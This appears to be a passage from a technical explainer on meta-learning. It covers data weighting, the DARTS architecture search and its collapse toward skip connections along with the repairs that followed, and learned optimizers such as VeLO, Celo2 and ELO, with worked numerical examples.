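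The choice of held-out data also affects whose writing is rated as valuable. The DataRater for the Pile, which is more than 97% English, gave low scores to multilingual text. When Calian and colleagues used curated conversations as the held-out data for instruction tuning, the DataRater strongly favoured forums and podcasts. They warn that if the held-out data underrepresents some groups or viewpoints, the filter may learn to remove text about them.

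In the STEM experiment, the target labels came from annotators with relevant degrees or software experience, and from checks of mathematical correctness. This target set, about 4% the size of the training data, determined how much each of 155,577 public votes counted. Weighting the votes this way makes sense for a reward model meant to judge proofs and code, but would be harder to justify for one meant to reflect public preferences. An AI system choosing its own training data would also have to decide what to use as the target. It could not use a meta-gradient to decide this, because computing one requires a target loss.

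## Searching for network architectures by gradient

In 2018, the best automatic searches for network architectures repeatedly trained a candidate network, measured its accuracy and used the result to choose the next candidate. Two such searches for image classifiers had taken 2,000 and 3,150 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) found a competitive network in four GPU-days.

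DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, replaces the discrete choice of an operation with continuous weights, much as data weighting does for the choice of an example. The network runs every candidate operation at once, and gradient descent adjusts how much each one contributes. DARTS became very popular, but it often chose bad networks, and much of the later research on it tried to explain why.

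### How DARTS works

DARTS designs a cell, a small block of operations whose stacked copies make up a network. A cell is a graph whose nodes hold intermediate results and whose edges carry those results to later nodes. In the image experiments, a cell has two input nodes (the outputs of the two previous cells), four intermediate nodes and an output node. Each intermediate node adds up what arrives from all earlier nodes, so a cell has 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 edges.

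Each edge has eight candidate operations. Four are convolutions, which slide a small grid of learned weights over the image to detect patterns. The other four have no weights to train. Two of them are pooling operations, which replace each small patch with its average or maximum. A skip connection passes its input on unchanged, and a zero operation outputs nothing, as if there were no connection.

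The relaxation gives each candidate k on an edge an architecture weight ηₖ. A softmax turns these weights into shares, and the edge outputs the mixture:

m = Σ pₖ oₖ(x), where pₖ = exp(ηₖ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ)

Here x is the edge's input and oₖ(x) is the output of candidate k. Researchers call the network that contains all the candidates a supernet. DARTS searches for two kinds of cell, a normal one and one that shrinks the image, so it has 2 × 14 × 8 = 224 architecture weights. These weights replace a choice among about 10¹⁸ possible pairs of cells.

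Suppose an edge has three candidates, whose outputs for one validation image are 5, 1 and 0. All the architecture weights start at 0, so each candidate's share is 1/3 and the edge's output m is 2. If the ideal output is 4 and the validation loss is ½(m − 4)², the loss changes with m at the rate 2 − 4 = −2. Raising ηₖ changes m at the rate pₖ(oₖ − m). The table shows one outer update with a learning rate of 0.5.

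| Candidate | Output | Slope of the loss | New architecture weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 5 | −2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Skip connection | 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.18 |
| Zero | 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0.13 |

The edge now outputs 3.62, and the loss falls from 2 to 0.07. If the search ended here, DARTS would keep only the convolution, so the output would jump to 5 and the loss would rise to 0.5. Retraining the convolution could lower the loss again, but the search has optimized a mixture that the final network doesn't use.

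#### Looking one step ahead

The architecture weights and the ordinary weights θ take turns. Half of the training images serve to lower the training loss L by adjusting θ, and the other half serve as validation data for adjusting η. The exact meta-gradient would require training the supernet to the end after every change in η. DARTS instead looks ahead by a single training step:

∇_η V(θ − α∇_θ L(θ, η), η)

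This is truncation at its shortest. With θ′ for the weights after that step, the chain rule splits the expression into two terms:

∇_η V(θ′, η) − α · ∂²L/∂η∂θ · ∇V(θ′)

The term on the left is the direct effect of changing the mixture while the weights stay fixed, and the term on the right is the effect of the mixture on the next training step. To avoid computing the second derivatives, DARTS moves θ a small distance ε forwards and backwards along ∇V(θ′), computes the slope of the training loss with respect to η at both points, and divides the difference by 2ε. A first-order version takes less compute by dropping the term on the right.

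Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of the dropped term using an example with one weight θ and one metaparameter η. The training loss is (θ − η)², so fully trained weights always equal η. The validation loss is ηθ − 2η + 1, which becomes (η − 1)² once θ = η, so the best choice is η = 1. The first-order slope is θ − 2, so the search settles at η = θ = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. Looking one step ahead with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the slope at θ = η to 2η − 2, which is zero at the correct value, η = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the search settles at about η = 1.67.

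#### Discretization

At the end of the search, DARTS turns the mixture back into an ordinary network. For each intermediate node, it keeps the two non-zero operations with the largest shares, each from a different earlier node, and deletes the rest. The supernet has only 8 narrow cells so that it fits in one processor's memory, while the final network has 20 wider ones and trains from scratch for 600 passes through the data. Because the result depends on the random starting point, Liu and colleagues ran the search four times and kept the cell that did best after brief training.

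### What it achieved

On CIFAR-10, DARTS nearly matched searches that used much more compute. In the table, "evolution" means keeping the best architectures and altering them at random. "Reinforcement learning" means training a second network to propose architectures and rewarding it according to their accuracy.

| Search | Method | Test error | GPU-days of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 2.55% | 3,150 |
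| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| DARTS, one step ahead | Gradient | 2.76% | 4 |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning with shared weights | 2.89% | 0.5 |
| DARTS, first-order | Gradient | 3.00% | 1.5 |
| 24 random architectures | Random | 3.29% | 4 |

The figures for DARTS leave out one GPU-day for choosing among the four cells and 1.5 for training the final network.

Most of the thousandfold saving probably comes from sharing weights, although Liu and colleagues credited the gradient. DARTS and ENAS both use a single set of weights for all the candidate architectures, so neither has to train each candidate from scratch. ENAS does not use a gradient with respect to the architecture, yet its search took half a GPU-day, or four GPU-days when Liu and colleagues ran it eight times.

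The search needed separate validation data. When Liu and colleagues adjusted both kinds of weight on the same images, the error rose to 3.56% with simultaneous updates and 4.16% with alternating ones, both worse than random search.

The cell also worked on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Its error of 26.7% was close to NASNet-A's 26.0%, though the best evolved network reached 24.3%. For language, DARTS designed a recurrent cell, which reads a text one word at a time. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, it reached a perplexity of 55.7, compared with 56.0 for the best hand-designed model and 59.4 for random search. On another collection, WikiText-2, it did worse than the same hand-designed model, with a perplexity of 69.6 against 63.3.

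### Collapse

Running a DARTS search for longer often produces much worse architectures. *DARTS+* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tracked the cells that DARTS would have chosen at different points in a search. As the search went on, skip connections replaced convolutions and the accuracy of the resulting networks fell, which the paper called collapse. A cell full of skip connections has few weights to train and does little more than copy its input. *Enhancing the Robustness, Efficiency, and Diversity of Differentiable Architecture Search* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2022) ran DARTS five times and found that the test error closely followed the percentage of skip connections.

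The supernet's validation error does not show when the search is moving away from the best architecture. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) built a space of only 81 architectures and trained them all in advance, so they knew which was best. DARTS got close to that architecture, then moved away from it after about 40 passes through the data, while the supernet's validation error settled at a low value.

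They also tested DARTS on four larger spaces, S1 to S4. S1 offers two operations per edge that had ranked well in earlier searches. S2 allows only a skip connection or a 3×3 convolution on each edge, and S3 adds the zero operation. These three spaces are subsets of the original, so they ought to be easier to search, but DARTS filled the cells with skip connections in all of them. S4 offers the 3×3 convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise. DARTS chose the noise for five of the cell's eight operations.

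The worst failure came in *NAS-Bench-201*, a benchmark by Dong and Yang (2020). They trained all 15,625 architectures in a small search space, so anyone can look up the accuracy of the architecture a search selects.

| Search | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|
| DARTS | 54.30% |
| ENAS | 53.89% |
| Random search with shared weights | 84.07% |
| GDAS | 93.61% |
| Random search | 93.70% |
| Evolution | 93.92% |
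| Best architecture in the space | 94.37% |

Every run of DARTS ended with a skip connection on every edge, whether or not it looked a step ahead. Dong and Yang suggest that this may be partly because DARTS used settings its designers had chosen for another search space. The other results in the table suggest that searching by gradient isn't the problem in itself. ENAS, which uses reinforcement learning, did just as badly, while GDAS, which searches by gradient, did almost as well as random search. GDAS trains one operation per edge at a time instead of a full mixture. Random search and evolution, which judge each architecture by training it separately, did better than every method that shares weights.

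### Why skip connections win

#### They help the supernet train

Deep networks are hard to train because gradients tend to shrink on their way back through many layers. Skip connections let gradients through undiminished, which made it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers. They help in training a supernet in the same way. *DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argues that a skip connection in DARTS is therefore both a candidate for the final network and an aid to training the supernet, and that its architecture weight reflects both roles.

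To show that gradient descent favours skip connections, DARTS- multiplied each skip connection in ResNet-50 by a trainable coefficient. Whether the coefficient started at 0, 0.5 or 1, it was close to 1 within about 40 passes through the data. To correct for this, DARTS- adds an extra skip connection to every edge and multiplies it by a coefficient β, which falls from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule during the search. The extra connection helps gradients flow, so the candidate skip connection no longer has to.

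If the explanation is right, a weaker extra connection should give less protection. In S3, the average error was 2.65% when β started at 1, 3.04% at 0.4, 3.11% at 0.1 and 4.58% at 0, which is ordinary DARTS. The extra connection also prevented collapse in searches three or four times as long as usual, and it raised average accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 from 54.30% to 93.80%.

Two other ways of limiting skip connections also made the results stable. Chu and Zhang (2020), in *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search*, added zero-mean random noise to the connections' inputs. Li and colleagues removed the connections from the search and put them back into the finished network.

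This explanation doesn't apply to S4, whose candidate operations don't include skip connections. There, DARTS selected random noise over a convolution, even though noise carries no signal and doesn't help gradients. DARTS- reduced the error on S4 too, from 7.20% to 2.86%, which suggests that a poorly trained supernet can lead to bad choices even without skip connections.

#### The supernet overfits

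Liang and colleagues attribute the problem to the supernet's weights fitting the training images too closely. In their searches, training accuracy reached 99%, while validation accuracy was 88% on CIFAR-10 and only 60% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They argue that the early cells still learn features that work on new images but the later cells do so less well, so the network does better on validation images if the later cells pass the early features on unchanged.

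To check this, they let cells at different depths have different designs. The search selected mostly convolutions for the early cells and mostly skip connections for the late ones. Ordinary DARTS gives all its normal cells the same design, so the skip connections favored in the late cells spread to the early ones. Changing the learning rate, adding regularization or moving images between the two halves of the data delayed collapse but did not prevent it.

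Their method, DARTS+, stops the search as soon as a normal cell contains two skip connections. This rule is simple and effective, but the limit of two is a human judgement about what a good cell looks like, which the search was supposed to find. Such rules can contribute more to accuracy than the search does. P-DARTS, another variant, also limits cells to two skip connections. When Chu and colleagues removed this limit and a related restriction, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 96.48%, below that of ordinary DARTS. It reached 97.28% when they replaced the restrictions with the extra skip connection from DARTS-.

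#### Sharp minima make discretization costly

The edge in the worked example lost accuracy when discretization replaced its mixture of operations with a single one. A supernet loses more accuracy when the validation loss rises more steeply around the point where the search ends. If the loss has curvature λ in some direction, moving a distance d in that direction from a minimum raises it by about ½λd², so the same move raises the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

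Zela and colleagues measured sharpness as the validation loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most, given by the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian with respect to the architecture weights. There are only a few hundred of these weights, so the full Hessian can be computed. The eigenvalue rose during the searches that collapsed. Over 24 searches in S1, its correlation with the final network's test error was 0.867. Discretization never caused a large drop in accuracy when the eigenvalue was low.

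They used this to develop two fixes. The first stops the search when the eigenvalue, averaged over several passes through the data, has risen by more than a third in five passes, and returns the architecture from before the rise. This lowered the average error in S1 from 4.66% to 3.05%. The second, RobustDARTS, runs four searches with different amounts of regularization on the ordinary weights and keeps the best cell. Stronger regularization kept the eigenvalue low and improved the results.

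Later experiments showed that a high eigenvalue does not reliably predict a bad network. In most of the searches by Chu and colleagues, the eigenvalue grew almost continuously, yet the final networks were good. They compared a DARTS search and a DARTS- search in S3 with similar eigenvalues, 0.52 and 0.42, and the resulting networks had accuracies of 94.84% and 97.58%. Chu and Zhang also found good networks at high eigenvalues. They point out that the curvature at one point is a poor guide to the loss further away, and discretization moves the architecture weights a long way. When Chu and colleagues shifted the architecture weights by larger amounts, accuracy fell less steeply for DARTS- than for DARTS. Sharpness over that larger distance could therefore still matter, even though the eigenvalue measures it poorly.

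#### Architecture weights do not measure an operation's value

Discretization assumes that the operation with the largest architecture weight is the most useful. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* by reducing one edge of a trained supernet to a single operation, training the rest until it converged again, and measuring the accuracy. In the search space S2, the skip connection had the larger architecture weight on 12 of 14 edges, but choosing the convolution gave better accuracy on half of them.

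Wang and colleagues also explain why a well-trained supernet would favour skip connections. In some networks, successive layers keep refining an estimate of the same features instead of computing new ones. Swapping layers in such a network does limited damage. When they swapped two edges in every cell of a DARTS supernet, accuracy fell from 88% to 81%. Swapping layers in VGG, which has no skip connections, reduced accuracy from 93% to 10%.

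If each edge refines the same estimate, its input is already a fairly good one. A single convolution's output is usually worse, because the rest of the mixture has not yet corrected it. Suppose the error of the input has variance 1, the error of the convolution's output has variance 3, and the two errors are independent. The mixture with the smallest error gives the skip connection a share of 0.75 and the convolution 0.25, and its error has variance

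0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75

The convolution gets the smaller share even though it produces the whole improvement from 1 to 0.75, since a skip connection alone would pass the estimate on unchanged. As the supernet improves, the inputs get closer to the ideal features and the skip connections' shares grow, which fits the observation that longer searches produce more skip connections.

Wang and colleagues therefore select operations by perturbation. They remove each operation on an edge in turn, keep the one whose removal lowers validation accuracy the most, briefly retrain the supernet, and move to the next edge. On ordinary DARTS supernets, this reduced the average CIFAR-10 error from 3.00% to 2.61%. Part of the gain came from the retraining, since selecting by architecture weight with the same retraining gave 2.85%.

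### Comparing the repairs

The table gives the percentage test error on CIFAR-10 for the four difficult spaces. Research groups chose and trained their final networks somewhat differently, so only large gaps in error mean much.

| Method | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.84 | 4.85 | 3.34 | 7.20 |
| Random search with shared weights | 3.23 | 3.66 | 2.95 | 8.07 |
| Early stopping by eigenvalue | 3.01 | 3.26 | 2.74 | 3.71 |
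| RobustDARTS | 2.78 | 3.31 | 2.51 | 3.56 |
| DARTS- | 2.68 | 2.63 | 2.42 | 2.86 |
| Selection by perturbation | 3.50 | 2.79 | 2.49 | 2.64 |
| Selection by perturbation, architecture weights never trained | 2.86 | 2.59 | 2.52 | 2.58 |

Selection by perturbation is the most informative fix because it leaves the search unchanged and alters only how the program picks the final cell. The supernets that had produced cells full of skip connections or noise also contained good cells. This suggests that the architecture weights are the main cause of collapse. It is compatible with the idea that skip connections help the supernet train, since an operation that helps training can get a large weight without being worth keeping.

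The result in the last row counts against differentiable search. Wang and colleagues fixed all the architecture weights at zero, so that every operation had an equal share throughout, and trained only the ordinary weights. Selection by perturbation then worked about as well as before, and sometimes better. On NAS-Bench-201, the error was 6.20% with fixed architecture weights and 11.89% with trained ones. The original DARTS space was an exception, where trained weights had the lower error, 2.61% compared with 2.87%. In most of these experiments, then, the meta-gradient did not improve on a supernet with selection by perturbation.

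### How much the search contributed

In its original experiments, DARTS beat a weak random search that tried 24 architectures. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, built a stronger random search that, like DARTS, shares weights. It trains a supernet by activating a random architecture at each step, uses the shared weights to score thousands of random architectures, and trains the best one from scratch. With about 10 GPU-days for each method, random search reached an average error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10 and their rerun of DARTS reached 2.78%. On the Penn Treebank, random search had a better perplexity than DARTS, 55.5 compared with 55.9, but repeating the random search with different seeds gave 56.5.

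The gradient had an advantage when both methods used DARTS's original settings, with error over four runs averaging 2.94% for DARTS and 3.45% for random search. Li and Talwalkar then narrowed the gap by training a wider supernet for longer and scoring more architectures. They also found that none of 12 recent papers on architecture search had published everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

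Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with an even simpler baseline, the average accuracy of a few architectures drawn at random from each method's search space and trained in the same way. DARTS beat this average by 0.32% on CIFAR-10, and the difference ranged from −0.13% to 0.25% on four other image datasets.

To see why the gains were so small, they trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space. Accuracy averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The cell Liu and colleagues published reached 97.24%, which is within one standard deviation of the average. Even a perfect search could have gained only about half a percentage point over the average random architecture.

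Human choices had much larger effects. The accuracy of the same random architectures differed by more than three percentage points between the simplest training procedure and the most elaborate, which used distorted images, more channels and longer training. Replacing the candidate operations with a deliberately inferior set lowered average accuracy by only 0.18 points, so Yang and colleagues credit most of the performance to the hand-designed structure of the cells. Using a different random seed changed an architecture's accuracy by 0.13 points on average, more than a third of the apparent gain from DARTS.

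Search helps more when the space contains bad options. In S4, random search with shared weights had an error of 8.07%, while the repaired versions of DARTS in the table above all got below 4%. In a space of building blocks for image classifiers on phones, Chu and colleagues report an ImageNet accuracy of 76.2% for DARTS- and 66.4% for ordinary DARTS. Repaired gradient search can therefore avoid bad operations. The evidence that it finds unusually good designs is much weaker, and in every case people wrote the list of operations it chose from.

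### Architecture search for language models

These experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and most involve image classifiers with a few million weights. No prominent language model of 2025 is known to have got its architecture from DARTS or a method derived from it. Models from 2026 are harder to judge because the companies with the strongest ones do not publish their architectures.

The automatic searches that developers have described have usually tested discrete choices. Nvidia made several of its Llama-Nemotron models (2025) by modifying Meta's Llama models with a method called Puzzle. For each block of a trained model, Puzzle prepares alternatives that use fewer computing resources, such as a narrower layer or one without attention, the operation that lets a model relate each word to earlier ones. It trains each alternative to imitate the block it would replace and scores how well the model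 works with it. An integer-programming solver then picks the combination with the best total score that meets limits on speed and memory.

Jet-Nemotron, another Nvidia project from 2025, does use a supernet. It starts from a trained language model and adds to each layer an alternative form of attention that needs less compute. Each training step uses a random mix of the two across the layers. A beam search, which extends a short list of the best partial solutions, then decides which layers should keep full attention. This is closer to Li and Talwalkar's random search than to DARTS, because it uses shared weights without an architecture gradient.

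Language models can also propose architectures. In the ASI-Arch project (2025), agents built on language models wrote code for new attention mechanisms, trained small models with them and used the results to plan further attempts. The project reported 1,773 experiments and 106 promising designs. These agents can write operations that nobody listed in advance, but testing each idea takes a training run.

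One likely reason gradient search has not spread to large language models is that it takes so much memory and computation. A DARTS supernet computes every candidate on every edge, so it needs several times as much of both as one ordinary network of the same size. Li and colleagues estimate that searching on the whole of ImageNet would take DARTS about 60 GPU-days, and they had to use a much smaller search space to reduce this to 4.7. Developers could search with a small model instead, but the best small architecture may not be the best large one. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures at two different depths, the rank correlation between the results was only 0.54, and some architectures moved by as many as 18 places.

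## How a learned optimizer is built and trained

DARTS chooses among operations that people have listed in advance. The outer loop can change more in a learned optimizer, where a neural network replaces the whole update formula, usually Adam. Researchers run the network on many small training tasks and adjust its weights until the models it trains reach lower losses.

### From a formula to a network

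At each step, Adam updates its two running averages, m for a weight's gradient g and v for the gradient's square:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

If we leave out two small corrections, Adam changes each weight by −αm/√v, where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, and v is a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient stays at 3, m settles at 3 and v at 9, so each step has size α. A constant gradient of 0.003 gives the same step, because dividing by √v cancels the gradient's scale. If the gradient alternates between 3 and −3, v is still 9 but m shrinks to about 0.16 in size, so each step is only about a twentieth of α.

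Adam is therefore a function that takes a weight's gradient history and returns a change in that weight. A learned optimizer puts a small network f in its place, and the network's own weights z are the metaparameters:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − f(gradient history; z)

In the simplest designs, the same network f updates every weight in the model using that weight's history, so one learned optimizer can train models of any size.

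Meta-training adjusts z. *µLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as the model's loss averaged over all the steps of a run and over a collection of tasks. Each task combines a dataset, a loss function and a set of starting weights. Averaging over the steps rewards fast progress throughout the run. Some researchers instead use only the loss at the end.

### The LSTM of 2016

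Researchers have experimented with learned update rules since about 1990. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues made the idea work on models with tens of thousands of weights. Their optimizer was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, with two layers of 20 units. It kept a separate memory for each weight in the model but used the same LSTM weights for all of them. The LSTM could learn what to remember about past gradients, so the researchers didn't have to choose running averages for it.

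Gradients vary widely in size, and small inputs tend to have little effect on a neural network when others are large. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore gave the LSTM two numbers for each gradient: its sign and the logarithm of its size, divided by 10. For gradients of 0.1 and 0.0001, the second number is −0.23 and −0.92 respectively, which are close enough in size for a network to handle together easily.

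The LSTM was trained by backpropagation, using runs of 100 steps cut into unrolls of 20. To avoid second derivatives, the training procedure treated the gradients entering the LSTM as fixed, even though those gradients depend on the LSTM's earlier updates. The meta-gradient therefore left out how each update changes later gradients.

On MNIST, the LSTM trained a network with 20 hidden units faster than Adam and three other standard formulas, all with tuned learning rates. It still did better when the network had 40 hidden units or a second hidden layer. But it had learned on networks with sigmoid units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, and it failed on a network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input.

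### VeLO

Running an LSTM for every weight takes a lot of computation. Earlier in 2022, Luke Metz and others at Google had replaced it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network with no memory of its own. Fixed formulas summarise the gradient history, and the MLP reads the results. Huang and colleagues list the 39 numbers it receives for each weight. They include:

- the gradient and the weight's current value
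- running averages of the gradient over three time scales, and one of its square
- running averages of the squared gradients in the weight's row and column of its matrix
- ratios of these averages, including m/√v
- 11 numbers that encode how many steps have passed

One of the ratios is essentially Adam's update before multiplication by the learning rate, so the MLP can come close to Adam just by passing that input on. The MLP outputs a direction d and a magnitude r, and the update is 0.001 · d · exp(0.001r). It has two hidden layers of four units each and fewer than 200 weights in total.

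An MLP that runs once for every weight has to be tiny, but a network that runs once for each weight matrix can be much larger without adding much compute. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) combines the two. An LSTM with 512 units takes in summary statistics for a matrix, the training loss and the fraction of the planned run completed, and outputs the weights of the small MLP that updates that matrix. Each matrix can therefore have its own update rule, which can change during training. The user specifies the number of training steps but no learning rate.

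VeLO learned to increase its step size at the start of training and decrease it towards the end, as hand-designed schedules do.

#### Four thousand TPU-months

Metz and colleagues generated the meta-training tasks automatically. A program picked a type of model, such as an image classifier or a small language model, and then a random width, depth, dataset and activation function. It also altered some tasks, for example by delaying the gradients or lowering the numerical precision. Some tasks took more than a thousand times as long as others, so a separate network predicted each task's running time to let the program pick fast ones more often.

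The objective was the loss at the end of training. Evolution strategies (ES) estimated its gradient from complete runs, which lasted 200 to 20,000 steps at first and up to 200,000 later. ES estimates get noisier as the number of metaparameters grows, and an LSTM with 512 inputs and 512 units has about 2 million weights. That may be one reason each outer update had to average over so many tasks, more than 130,000 in the first phase.

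Meta-training VeLO used up to about 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for roughly a month. The researchers watched the results as it ran and changed the batch size, learning rate and mix of tasks by hand. They described the procedure as "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated" and had the resources for only one run at full scale. VeLO outperformed Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 of their small test tasks, but it did worse on much larger models.

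### Celo2, line by line

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, went back to a single small MLP and added several hand-designed steps around it. For each weight matrix, one training step works as follows:

1. Update the running averages. Celo2 keeps three averages of the gradient, with decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and one of the squared gradient, with a decay rate of 0.95. It also keeps averages for each row and column.
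2. Build the input features from these averages, and divide each feature by its root mean square (RMS) over the matrix. The features are similar to those of the 2022 MLP, without the 11 numbers for the step count.
3. Run the MLP once for each weight. It has two hidden layers of eight units and one output, the direction.
4. Arrange the outputs as a matrix and orthogonalize it, which makes the update about equally strong in every direction it covers.
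5. Divide the result by its RMS.
6. Multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the weights.

With P for the weight matrix, U for the result of line 5 and λ for an optional weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, the last line is

P ← P − α(U + λP)

Line 4 comes from Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and others designed by hand in 2024. A gradient matrix often has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and Muon amplifies the weak ones. It does this by a method called Newton–Schulz iteration, which scales the matrix down to an overall size of 1 and then applies this formula five times:

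X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

For a diagonal matrix, the formula acts on each diagonal entry separately. Suppose the MLP's output has 3 and 0.3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Stage | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the MLP | 3 | 0.3 |
| Scaled to size 1 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| After one iteration | 0.705 | 0.338 |
| After two iterations | 1.109 | 0.989 |
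| After five iterations | 0.702 | 0.709 |
| Divided by the RMS | 1.41 | 1.42 |

The first direction was ten times as strong as the second, and now they are almost equal. Their strengths do not have to be exactly 1, because line 5 rescales the matrix. Without line 4, the final values would be 1.99 and 0.20.

Line 5 prevents the MLP from making an update too large, even on a model unlike any it was trained on, because only the learning rate determines the update's overall size. The user therefore has to tune the learning rate, which VeLO had made unnecessary. Moudgil and colleagues accepted this drawback because Celo, their earlier optimizer, had learned its own step-size schedule and failed on large models.

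Celo2 uses Adam instead of the MLP to update the biases and, in language models, the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token). A variant, Celo2-base, uses the MLP for all weights and skips line 4.

### Meta-training on tiny images

The MLP learned its update rule from just four tasks. Each task was to train a small network to classify images from one standard dataset: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Moudgil and colleagues shrank the images to 8×8 pixels to speed up the runs.

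Persistent evolution strategies (PES), which correct for truncation, updated the MLP after every 50 training steps. Runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, with lengths sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half were shorter than about 450. The objective was the average loss over the run.

To get more variety from four tasks, the program multiplied a model's starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. The model divided its weights by the same factor whenever it used them, so its outputs stayed the same but its gradients changed scale. The MLP therefore had to learn a rule that worked at any scale.

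Meta-training took 100,000 outer updates and 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. VeLO's meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours, which Moudgil and colleagues estimate is about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

### ELO

When every run starts from random weights, meta-training repeatedly covers the first few hundred steps. The optimizer soon handles these well, but small errors in its updates accumulate, so failures tend to come later in a run. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues published ELO, a method that devotes more of meta-training to those later steps. It can train different kinds of learned optimizer, including the 2022 MLP and Celo2.

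#### Resuming earlier runs

After each unroll, ELO saves the complete state at the step with the lowest loss, which is where the model stopped improving or began to diverge. The next unroll resumes from this state with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise starts from new random weights, so successive unrolls can take a model far beyond the usual 2,000 steps. When Huang and colleagues raised this probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the latest step that meta-training reached rose from 5,153 to 91,221. ELO also saves the running totals of perturbations that PES needs, so resuming adds no bias.

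On its own, resuming so often made meta-training unstable. Early in meta-training, the optimizer makes large errors, which compound over long runs. The meta-gradients became much larger and noisier, and the resulting optimizer did poorly at training a language model. In severe cases, meta-training collapsed.

#### Imitating an expert first

ELO prevents this by having the learned optimizer first imitate a hand-designed one, called the expert. This is either Muon or AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. At each training step, both optimizers compute an update, and the model's weights move by a mixture of the two. The learned optimizer's share s rises from 0 to 1 over the course of meta-training. The objective changes at the same rate:

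(1 − s) × imitation loss + s × training loss

At first, the learned optimizer is trained only to imitate the expert optimizer, whose updates keep the model on a sensible path. By the end, the learned optimizer makes all the updates itself and is trained only to reduce the training loss, so it can improve on the expert.

The imitation loss has separate terms for direction and length. The direction term is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two updates, and the length term is the difference between their lengths. If the expert's update is (3, 4), an update of (4, 3) has the right length and a direction term of 0.04, while (6, 8) has the right direction and a length term of 5. Huang and colleagues found that weighting direction by 0.7 and length by 0.3 worked best, and that this did better than penalising the squared difference between the updates.

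Imitation alone made meta-training stable and greatly improved the optimizer. Adding resumption helped further, especially late in long runs. AdamW was the better expert for the MLP that treats each weight separately, while Muon was better for Celo2, which already contains Muon's orthogonalization step. ELO increased Celo2's meta-training time from about 5.2 to 6.4 hours on the same processor.

### Estimating the gradient instead of computing it

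VeLO, Celo2 and ELO estimate the meta-gradient with evolution strategies (ES) or variants of it, rather than backpropagating through training. Thérien and colleagues explain that researchers do this because backpropagation has problems over long unrolls. Using ES gives up most of the efficiency of exact gradients and favours very small networks. Celo2's MLP has only a few hundred weights, and larger versions did slightly worse.

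A recent exception suggests that backpropagation can still work if the design limits what the optimizer can do. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) describes an optimizer with 37,389 weights. It stores averages of past gradients over separate periods: the latest gradient, the two before it, the four before those, and so on. For each group of up to 256 model weights, a network sets each average's share of the update. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, and a learned scale between 0 and 2 multiplies the weighted sum. Every update is therefore a limited combination of gradients that the model has already produced.

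Choi and colleagues trained this network by backpropagating through 20 steps at a time, in runs of 160 steps on four models with fewer than 10,000 weights each. Training took only 64 outer updates and 0.87 GPU-hours. Evolution strategies (ES) would need about 37,000 perturbations to reduce the noise in a single update to the size of the gradient. But the unrolls were as short as those of 2016, so this result does not show that backpropagation works over thousands of steps.

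### How much of the optimizer is learned

Moudgil and colleagues changed parts of Celo2-base one at a time and used each version to train a language model with 30 million parameters. The table gives the model's validation loss, so lower is better.

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2-base | 3.812 |
| 16 units per hidden layer instead of 8 | 3.857 |
| Decay rate of 0.999 instead of 0.95 for squared gradients | 3.893 |
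| Magnitude as a second output | 3.900 |
| No output normalization | 3.961 |
| Output normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| 4 units per hidden layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| No random rescaling of starting weights | 4.417 |

Randomly rescaling the starting weights, a technique people designed, made the largest difference. Normalizing the output also helped, but only if the MLP had been trained with it. On a larger language model, orthogonalization and using Adam for some weights both improved Celo2-base further.

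Celo2's MLP weights were learned from tiny images alone, but the researchers compared decay rates and layer sizes by how well each version trained a language model. Huang and colleagues similarly chose ELO's resumption probability of 0.8 by training a 124-million-parameter language model, although 0.1 had worked best on their smaller image task. In both cases, people ran a further outer loop by hand, using tasks much closer to the intended use.

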